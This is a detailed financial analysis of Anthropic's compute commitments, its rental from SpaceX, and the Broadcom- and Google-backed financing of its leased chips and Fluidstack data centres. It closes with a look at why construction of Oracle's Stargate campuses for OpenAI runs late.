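| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
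| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | After a breach, or for capacity not delivered |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of Anthropic's total at the time. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion and receive nothing in return.

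This affects where Anthropic runs its work long before the contract ends. While Anthropic expects to fall short of a minimum, it saves no money by moving work to a cheaper supplier. The minimum therefore ties it to its supplier, much as the $250 billion commitment ties OpenAI to Azure.

Suppliers lose revenue when they deliver late, even under take-or-pay, because they are paid only as they deliver the capacity. Microsoft's contract is the most explicit, and lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If a building is late, Microsoft loses the fees and perhaps the order, while Anthropic goes without the compute. A delay by Google or Amazon would release Anthropic only if it amounted to a serious breach and the supplier failed to fix it.

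A minimum payment also protects the provider only if the customer can pay it. Anthropic's minimum with Amazon equals about 19% of the $578 billion in orders that Amazon's cloud business had on its books at the end of September. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon would probably renegotiate before trying to enforce the full amount, because Anthropic would pay less if it went bankrupt.

Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic. Under agreements signed in March and April 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5 billion. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, although that amount would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the public offering. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion.

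Both offers come with conditions. Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon pays only as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Weak sales or late data centres could therefore delay the money just when Anthropic needs it.

### Contracts that may never take effect

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24%, is not firm. Anthropic describes this portion as contracts that a party already has the right to end, or that will begin only if a condition is met, such as the supplier's ability to secure "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026).

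Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. It expects to pay the other $209.5 billion later, mainly because the capacity does not exist yet. Before it can bill Anthropic, a supplier without a building has to find a lender, sign a lease, obtain permits and electricity, and install the chips, which usually takes more than a year. A supplier that can start billing within a year must already have its loan and building, so its contract no longer depends on those conditions and Anthropic counts it as firm.

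The conditional contracts make up a large part of the capacity that Anthropic is counting on from late 2027, even though only a small sum is due under them in the first year. Some are already in trouble. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for securing a building. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that Nscale, the provider, had not found by mid-November.

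Subtracting the conditional contracts leaves $681.6 billion. Not all of that is firm, because it appears to include most of Anthropic's rental from SpaceX, which either side can end in 2027. At full delivery, the rental costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $12.4 billion for June to September 2027. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of conditional spending for the whole year, so most of the rental is probably not counted as conditional. Without the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could avoid, its firm obligations are roughly $600 billion.

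Conditional contracts could reduce Anthropic's future bill if demand for AI weakened. Lenders would probably become more cautious, some suppliers would fail to raise money, and Anthropic would no longer owe them for future capacity. If credit became scarce while demand stayed strong, however, Anthropic would lose capacity that it could have sold.

### Long commitments, short customer contracts

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can get out of its compute contracts. Businesses that pay by usage supplied $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%, and many of them can cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contractually promised Anthropic only $10.8 billion of future revenue, about 15% of what it must pay for compute and other commitments in the year to September 2027.

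In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. If revenue had been 20% lower and the compute bill had stayed the same, compute would have taken 73 cents of each dollar. The amount left for salaries and everything else would have fallen by 48%, from $7.1 billion to $3.7 billion. If revenue had been 42% lower, the same compute bill would have taken all of it.

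Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly two dollars per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025. By the first half of 2026, that had dropped to 55 cents because sales had grown faster than the bills for capacity the company had ordered in advance.

Anthropic now needs more growth to keep that ratio from rising. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 averages $17.7 billion a quarter, more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Contract payments don't match accounting expenses exactly, but the difference is too large for timing alone to explain.

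A rough calculation shows how much depends on revenue through 2030. Suppose revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for the next 17 quarters.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | 132 |
| Proceeds of the share sale, before fees | 79 |
| Revenue at the third-quarter level | 288 |
| Payments under existing commitments | −452 |
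| Other costs at the third-quarter rate, excluding non-cash donation charges | −96 |
| Shortfall | about −48 |

Anthropic could close that gap by ending the SpaceX rental in 2027, which would save at least $70 billion if the schedule includes the rental in full. If revenue settled 20% below the third-quarter level, the shortfall would be about $106 billion, and Anthropic would probably also need to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate with its suppliers. The calculation ignores tax, interest and any conditional contracts that fall through, so it is only a rough estimate.

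Recent figures show little sign of customers leaving. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. These figures are strong evidence of demand in 2026, but little evidence of demand in 2029, when many of the same bills will still be due. Anthropic expects its growth to slow. It offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would shift some of its risk to them.

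Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for slow growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. This is cautious, but even if the forecasts are accurate, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower still.

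### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting compute from SpaceX, a competitor that makes the Grok models. SpaceX rents out capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II data centres in Memphis. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic first announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by June the agreement covered about 325,000 chips at two sites for $1.25 billion a month, with lower fees in May and June. The full rate is about $5.30 per chip-hour, less than half the roughly $11.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX from October, though the chips may be of different generations.

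The agreed price applied until May 2029, so Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the three-year total at nearly $45 billion. But either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. In its May prospectus, SpaceX mentioned no waiting period before the companies could use this right. By 12 June, it was describing an initial three months during which neither could give notice.

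The two companies changed and added to the agreements several times up to October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, for two agreements |
| Highest possible total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would end by about the middle of 2027. At $3.1 billion a month, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December until the agreements ended, less than a fifth of the headline amount. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors calls the headline value of such a contract a ceiling.

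Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's." Rental prices were rising, so a short contract would let SpaceX raise the price or find a customer who paid more. It would also let SpaceX take the chips back to train its own models.

SpaceX also cited the short term when the Securities and Exchange Commission asked why it had not published the agreements. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX answered on 1 June that its business did not depend on these agreements to that extent, given the 90-day exit, and that it could easily find other users for the capacity because frontier AI compute was scarce.

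In the third quarter, an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.03 billion, up from 19.5% in the second quarter. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would make Anthropic a bigger customer for SpaceX than the US government. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the same quarter.

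SpaceX has customers besides Anthropic and Google. The newest was due to start paying $1.11 billion a month on 1 December (The News International, *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer*, 2026). To replace Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would need almost three more customers of that size, all looking for capacity at about the same time.

Anthropic would have just as much trouble replacing SpaceX. At full delivery the rental costs $9.3 billion a quarter, close to Anthropic's total compute bill for the third quarter. SpaceX could give notice in January 2027 and have the first part of the capacity back in April, half a year before most of the conditional contracts start supplying any. Each company could badly hurt the other by leaving early, which makes a sudden exit less likely. A large price increase seems more likely, because SpaceX could threaten to give notice whenever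 another buyer offered more.

### The price of compute at short notice

Anthropic rents compute at short notice when demand exceeds the capacity it has under long contracts. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on these short-notice rentals, more than half of its total compute bill, and told investors that such capacity "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That spending is close to the $5.03 billion that SpaceX received from Customer B, so the SpaceX rental probably accounted for much of it, although neither company has confirmed this.

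Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It said the loss was mainly due to the short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin still fell from 19% to 15%, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute.

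Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term compute. If the premium was 50%, for example, the compute it bought for $5.0 billion would have cost $3.3 billion under a long contract, or $1.7 billion less. A 13% premium would be enough to account for the $567 million loss.

The 50% figure is plausible because it would also explain why compute costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. At long-term prices, the third-quarter figure would have been about 48 cents. The match is only suggestive, because Anthropic had already rented some SpaceX capacity in the second quarter and also gained from using its chips more efficiently. Some of the new capacity may also have gone to research that will earn money later.

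The extra compute still brought in less revenue per dollar spent than before. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose by $4.3 billion and its quarterly revenue by $5.4 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue came with about 80 cents of additional compute spending.

Turning customers away would also have hurt Anthropic. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Some of those limits come from the plans customers choose, so the survey doesn't directly measure a shortage of chips. But it suggests that Anthropic was short of capacity even after paying a premium for more.

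Short-term compute is also the easiest cost to cut. If revenue fell by 20% and Anthropic could drop all $5.0 billion of its short-term capacity, compute would take 36 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 73. It could not do this immediately, because it would have to keep paying SpaceX for months during the notice periods. Anthropic pays more per chip for short-term capacity partly as insurance, to avoid another commitment lasting seven or ten years.

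Anthropic plans to replace this capacity with cheaper, long-term compute through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the buildings and electricity, and Anthropic leases the chips. Its rent under a five-year arrangement backed by Broadcom comes to $125.2 billion. Anthropic secures building space early and orders chips later, when it has a clearer idea of its needs. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because SpaceX charges more per month than any other supplier and has the shortest notice period. But Anthropic can replace SpaceX only as fast as other capacity arrives.

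### Many suppliers, unfinished capacity

In the Morningstar interview *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it buys computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. He warns that this room is limited, because contracted capacity may still lack permits, power or working chips.

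Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips across different clouds. If one supplier is late, Anthropic can move some work elsewhere without rewriting its programs from scratch. It is also less exposed than OpenAI to a fault in a new generation of Nvidia chips, because its two largest long-term suppliers design their own chips.

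The Herfindahl–Hirschman concentration index shows how much of this protection depends on uncertain contracts. The results below cover Anthropic's main suppliers, count each contract at either its maximum or minimum value, and exclude leases.

| Suppliers counted | Total value | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda | $476 billion | about 2,050 |
| Without Nscale and Lambda | $397 billion | about 2,750 |
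| Without SpaceX as well | $276 billion | about 3,800 |

Across all six suppliers, Anthropic's purchases are spread almost as widely as if they were split equally among five. If only the three suppliers with the firmest contracts are counted, the concentration index is higher than OpenAI's 3,300, which also includes contracts for unbuilt capacity. Anthropic looks diversified mostly because of suppliers whose contracts could end or never begin.

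Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's strongest suppliers, but they also invest in it, buy its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Microsoft also rents chip capacity from other companies, and it told investors in late October that some of this was running late. A contract with Microsoft therefore does not always protect Anthropic from delays at a smaller, weaker company.

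Anthropic also acknowledges that suppliers could fail for the same reason. In the November amendment, it warned that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that without that financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". As with OpenAI's suppliers, several could be delayed at once if lenders become wary.

Suppose $1 billion of compute fails to arrive for one quarter. Anthropic saves $1 billion if it doesn't have to pay for the missing compute, but renting a replacement at a 50% premium would cost $1.5 billion. If it can't find a replacement, it has to limit customers' use or delay its own research. Anthropic earned an average of $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter, so it could lose up to about $1.7 billion in sales if all the missing capacity would have served customers. Rolfes describes the choices as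 limiting use, making new customers wait, or paying more elsewhere.

The case that Anthropic has room for error is fairly strong until September 2027. In November it expected to pay $69.8 billion over the twelve months to that date, only 6% of which is conditional, and it has ample cash to rent replacements. Its biggest exposure in that period is to SpaceX, which could withdraw. After that, the case depends increasingly on buildings that don't yet have financing or permits. Anthropic's payment schedule shows when it expects to pay for that capacity, which is weaker evidence of delivery than a count of the megawatts already under construction.

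## Anthropic's leased chips and buildings: who lends and who bears the loss

Lenders are already financing some of the unfinished data centres that Anthropic is counting on, and the chips that will go into them. By August 2026, investors had committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Other companies borrowed this money against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses on the chips if the rent stopped, and Google agreed to do the same for the buildings.

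### How the chip lease works

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the money through a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform.

1. Investors led by funds of Apollo, an American investment firm, commit $34.5 billion of loans to the vehicle. Apollo's Atlas SP unit adds $800 million of its own capital, which makes it in effect the vehicle's owner.
2. As racks of chips arrive, the lenders release the money in about 16 payments over a little more than a year. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
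3. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the loans.

Paying out the loans in stages keeps the amount lent from greatly exceeding the value of the equipment that secures it. It also makes the deal less attractive to some investors, who must keep money ready without earning the full interest on it. 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单* reports that some declined to take part for this reason. It also cites a Financial Times report that some bidders could not see Anthropic's accounts beforehand.

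The loans come in three classes with different risks. The terms below are from Communications Today's *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

| Class | Amount | Annual interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
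| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 notes. Buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's insurance company, which needs safe, steady income to pay pensions and annuities. If government bonds yield 4%, the average interest rate across the three classes is about 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years at that rate takes about $8.2 billion a year, a rough estimate of Anthropic's rent once all the racks are running.

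The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, or $660 million a year less on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most that Broadcom's backstop could be worth to A2 investors, because they are also repaid before B investors.

### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

Suppose Anthropic defaults when all $34.5 billion is outstanding, and the racks sell for half that amount, $17.25 billion. The whole sum goes to the holders of A1 and A2, who are owed $30 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $12.75 billion. The B investors lose all $4.5 billion, and Atlas SP loses its $800 million.

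The same calculation for other sale prices gives these results, in billions of dollars, ignoring unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | B investors lose | A1 and A2 investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.05 (90% of the debt) | 0 | 3.45 | 0 |
| 27.60 (80%) | 2.40 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 17.25 (50%) | 12.75 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 6.90 (20%) | 23.10 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 29.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 |

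The last row reflects the limit on Broadcom's support. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. On these figures, the limit would matter only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. It may never matter, because Anthropic will start paying for the early racks before the last ones arrive, so the senior debt should peak somewhat below $30 billion.

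An early default is the most dangerous for lenders. If the vehicle repays the loans evenly, it will owe only $17.25 billion after two and a half years, and a sale at half the original price would then repay all the lenders.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can sell the racks, or it can take over the lease and look for another customer, which makes sense if rents are high. In late 2026 rents were very high, and a tenant that gave up modern chips would have been easy to replace. But Anthropic is most likely to default when demand for AI has collapsed, which is also when used chips would be cheapest. TPUs also have fewer potential buyers than Nvidia's chips, because few developers have software that runs on them. Half price is therefore not an extreme assumption for a sale after a default, though it would have looked absurdly low in November 2026.

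Unlike an outside insurer, a supplier has already made a profit on the sale, which gives it a reason to accept this risk. In the half-price example, Broadcom's payment equals 37% of the $34.5 billion. Broadcom's gross margin across all its products was 69% in the quarter to May 2026. It probably earns less on racks, which contain many parts it buys from others, but it could lose much of the guarantee and still be not much worse off than without the order. Competition also influenced Broadcom's decision. 张 reports that Hock Tan, its chief executive, was wary of such guarantees as late as March and changed his mind as Nvidia used similar support to sell its own chips.

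Broadcom could afford one such loss. In early May it held $19.6 billion in cash and owed $64.9 billion, and its operations generated $10.5 billion in cash in one quarter. The rating agency S&P still judged the backstop mildly negative for Broadcom's credit.

### The five Fluidstack sites

Anthropic rents the buildings for its chips through Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds and runs clusters of AI chips. At each site, a developer sets up a project company, which borrows to build the data centre and then rents it to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack. The table's figures for debt and critical IT load come from Epoch AI, and the last column is calculated from them.

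| Site | Developer | Critical IT load | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
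| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The developers at River Bend and Meridian Arc borrowed over 50% more per megawatt than those at the other three sites. Their buildings may not have cost more, since developers can also pay for construction with their own money. But if costs rise, a site that relies more on debt has less of the developer's money to absorb losses before they reach the lenders.

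Google reduces the lenders' risk by covering part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. It backs $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at Lake Mariner, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from Paul, Weiss, a law firm that worked on the financing. In return, Google received rights to acquire about 14% of TeraWulf. At Abernathy it backs $1.3 billion. Both amounts match the projects' debt, so Google has in effect promised enough to repay the lenders. It has not promised enough to cover all the rent that Fluidstack owes the developers under the leases, which is $6.7 billion over ten years at Lake Mariner and $9.5 billion over 25 years at Abernathy.

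### Who pays if Lake Mariner is late

Google's support at Lake Mariner applies if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying, but not if a building is unfinished. In a filing on its August 2025 leases, TeraWulf told investors that the backstop for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins, which is also when Fluidstack's rent starts. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf, which has committed to fund the buildings' completion.

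| Event | Fluidstack and Anthropic | TeraWulf | Lenders | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building is late | Pay no rent, but lack the space | Waits for rent and pays any extra building costs | Rely on TeraWulf and any money set aside for interest | Owes nothing |
| Fluidstack ends the lease because of the delay | Must find other space | Needs a new tenant | Hold a claim on an unfinished building without a tenant | Owes nothing |
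| The building opens, then Fluidstack stops paying | Fluidstack defaults | Depends on which remedy Google chooses | Receive Google's support | Pays missed rent and takes over the lease, or pays a termination fee |

The lenders have $3.2 billion at risk during construction. The project company owes them 7.75% interest, or $248 million a year, whether or not the building is open. A six-month delay to the whole site would add $124 million of interest with no rent to pay it. Epoch AI thinks the high rate partly reflects the chance of such delays.

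TeraWulf has limited income to cover a shortfall. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company's data centre leases brought in $63 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double the previous quarter. That is almost exactly one quarter's interest on the Lake Mariner debt. Even if all of it came from Fluidstack, it is less than two-fifths of the $168 million a quarter that Fluidstack's ten-year contract averages, so most of the contracted rent had not started by the end of September.

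TeraWulf could also lose its tenant if construction is long delayed. It warns buyers of its notes that tenants may in some circumstances end their leases if construction falls far behind. Force majeure gives TeraWulf more time, but the interest keeps adding up while Fluidstack waits. In October TeraWulf's chief executive rejected analysts' descriptions of its unfinished data centres as stranded assets. *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears* (Moadel, 2026) describes a defence based on the order in which the company builds. The 7% rise in the share price is poor evidence that construction is on schedule.

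The other developers were also at an early stage. Cipher recorded its first data centre lease revenue in the third quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Hut 8 (2026) said in November that its contracted projects were still advancing toward delivery.

Late buildings also disrupt the chip financing, because the racks are going to Fluidstack's sites. Apollo (2026) announced that deployment there would start in mid-2026. If a building is late and the racks have not yet shipped, the lenders hold back their next payment and Broadcom makes the sale later. If the vehicle has already bought the racks, it owes interest on chips that nobody can use. For chips bought with one of 16 equal payments, or about $2.2 billion, a three-month wait would add roughly $32 million of interest and use up $108 million of their value,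 assuming they lose it evenly over five years. The chips would keep losing value even if the lenders agreed to wait for their interest.

Anthropic has also begun to buy equipment that could stand idle if a building were late. According to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), the company is committing $3.4 billion to 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. The generators should become available over the next two years.

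### Does finance limit the growth of compute?

In August 2026 Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. Investors had committed nearly $50 billion to a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. They arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly in the spring. They also bought $4.5 billion of B notes without a backstop, so some were willing to rely on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips.

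That unsupported part was only 13% of the chip debt. The rest is evidence only that investors will lend to Broadcom's customers when Broadcom shares the risk. Epoch AI acknowledges the suppliers' role and expects lenders to become more comfortable as the first deals build up a record of payments, though by August that record was only two months old.

In a larger deal in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another set of Broadcom chips, which Anthropic will lease from 2027. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story, puts the senior loans at about $43.5 billion, while other reports put them at about $42 billion. Broadcom supports these loans but not the remaining $18 billion or more of junior debt, half of which Blackstone committed to provide.

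Lenders therefore took on about four times as much direct exposure to Anthropic as they had in June, which supports Epoch AI's view. But the deal nearly failed. Several banks considered pulling out in the weeks before the announcement because interest rates were rising and they thought the return was too low for the risk, according to *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* (董, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Tan spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and kept them in the deal by accepting higher interest rates and promising stronger protection against losses.

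The banks now have to sell part of the debt they have promised to fund. They plan to offer about $21 billion of bonds from early 2027, when the chips start to arrive. Because they have agreed to cap the interest rate on the loans, they would have to sell the bonds at a loss if market rates rose far enough. Many banks were also reportedly still holding AI loans they had meant to pass on, which left them less room for new ones. Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, even after roughly doubling the yield.

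Higher interest rates alone would not slow Anthropic much. Raising the rate on a five-year chip loan from 6% to 7% increases the yearly payment by less than 3%, because most of each payment repays the amount borrowed. Payments on building loans are more sensitive to rates because these loans can run much longer. On a 20-year loan, going from 7% to 8% increases the payment by about 8%. Developers can recover some of this increase by charging higher rents in new leases, but not in leases already signed at a fixed price.

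Refusals to lend do far more damage than higher interest rates, and lenders were already turning down smaller companies. Nscale still had not found the money on which its contract with Anthropic depends. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI's conclusion was therefore still correct for projects with a guarantor as strong as Broadcom, but not for the cloud companies and developers that lacked one.

The Bank of England was more concerned about the risk to lenders than to the labs. In its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026, it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) quotes the Bank calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing of this kind makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The Bank also thought share prices still looked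 stretched on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

Anthropic's chip leases fit the description fairly well. Broadcom sells the chips, guarantees most of the debt that pays for them and depends on Anthropic's rent to avoid paying out on that guarantee. Google helps design the chips, owns part of Anthropic and supports the leases on the buildings. Each vehicle holds one set of assets and debts, so the structure is easier to follow than the Bank's wording might suggest. But outsiders cannot easily see how many such promises one company has made, or how many would fall due together.

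The hyperscalers also compete with these projects for the same lenders' money. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the same Reuters story. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of the five hyperscalers' commitments to future spending as of late October. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it greatly overstates what they must raise soon. But Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were already spending more cash than their businesses generated.

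Google could still keep its promises to the lenders at the five sites, and it could absorb a much larger loss than Broadcom could. Repaying all $15.2 billion of the sites' debt would cost Google the equivalent of about 7% of the $205 billion that Alphabet planned to invest in 2026, the top of the range given in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

### Many developers, two guarantors

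Broadcom's guarantee on the October financing differs slightly from the one in June. If Anthropic defaults and the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount, Broadcom must pay the shortfall. If $63 billion were unpaid and the racks sold for half of that, Broadcom would owe about $14.2 billion. With the $12.75 billion from the June example, it would owe about $27 billion in total, well above the $19.6 billion in cash it held in May.

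Broadcom could owe at most about $75 billion under the two agreements, more than all its existing debt. Its liability under each should peak at a different time, because Anthropic will have repaid part of the June financing by the time the last chips financed in October arrive. Broadcom considers it unlikely that it will have to pay. Moody's, another rating agency, described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies. But Broadcom made these two deals within five months, and Moody's warned that the risk would grow if it made several such deals in a short time.

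More such financing may follow. In June, Apollo announced a platform for over 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the June price of $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, Broadcom's finance chief said the platform is meant to help the two labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and their upfront investments.

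Using several developers gives Anthropic real protection. A flood or a late grid connection at Barber Lake need not delay River Bend, and work can proceed at all five sites at once. The developers' shares of megawatts, with Abernathy counted as TeraWulf's, give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration of about 2,900, somewhat lower than for three equal suppliers. But all five sites have the same direct tenant, Fluidstack, and the same final customer, Anthropic, so the index is at its maximum of 10,000 when measured by tenant or by final customer.

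The two chip financings and the five building projects come to about $113 billion of debt. Broadcom supports around $73 billion of that, and Google could support as much as $15 billion once all the leases have begun. More than three-quarters of the lending therefore depends on the credit of two companies. Both would be weaker in the kind of slump that might cause Anthropic to default, since Broadcom would be selling fewer AI chips and Google's stake in Anthropic would be worth less.

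Because of the guarantees, one lab's financial trouble can affect another lab's financing. If Anthropic stopped paying and Broadcom had to pay $27 billion, lenders would probably charge more for the next loan Broadcom guaranteed, or refuse its guarantee. OpenAI could then find it harder to finance its own Broadcom chips, even if it had paid every bill and its buildings had opened on time.

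## Oracle's campuses for OpenAI: why construction runs late

Oracle has the largest of OpenAI's compute contracts, reportedly worth $300 billion, but most of the buildings needed to fulfil it are unfinished. The Stargate programme has seven US campuses. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Oracle will own the hardware at five of them. The table shows what was visible in satellite images from early 2026. Capacity means the power of the whole site, not just the critical IT load.

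| Site | Developer | Planned capacity | Construction began | Projected completion | State, February to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 | Four of eight buildings running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 | Steel frames, first roof |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack Infrastructure | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
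| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Late 2028 | Foundations |

The five sites total 8.1 gigawatts, of which 0.6 gigawatts (7%) was running in April. SoftBank will own the hardware at the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio.

### The order of work

A developer first needs land and permission to build on it. It also needs electricity, so it must either apply for a grid connection or build a power plant on the site, which requires fuel and separate permits. Builders then level the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell (the frame, roof and walls). Inside, electricians install transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming electricity, and switchgear, which distributes it and cuts it off if there is a fault. Pipe fitters install the cooling.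 Finally, technicians bring in the racks of chips, connect them and run them at full load to find faults before the customer starts using them.

Many of these jobs can go on at the same time.

| Step | Can overlap with | Must come before |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building permits | Design, equipment orders, power applications | Foundations |
| Grid connection or power plant | Construction of the building | Energisation |
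| Foundations and shell | Power works, manufacture of equipment | Most indoor work |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | Work on neighbouring buildings | Running the chips |
| Chip installation | Testing of finished halls | Full-load tests |
| Energisation and testing | Construction of later buildings | Revenue |

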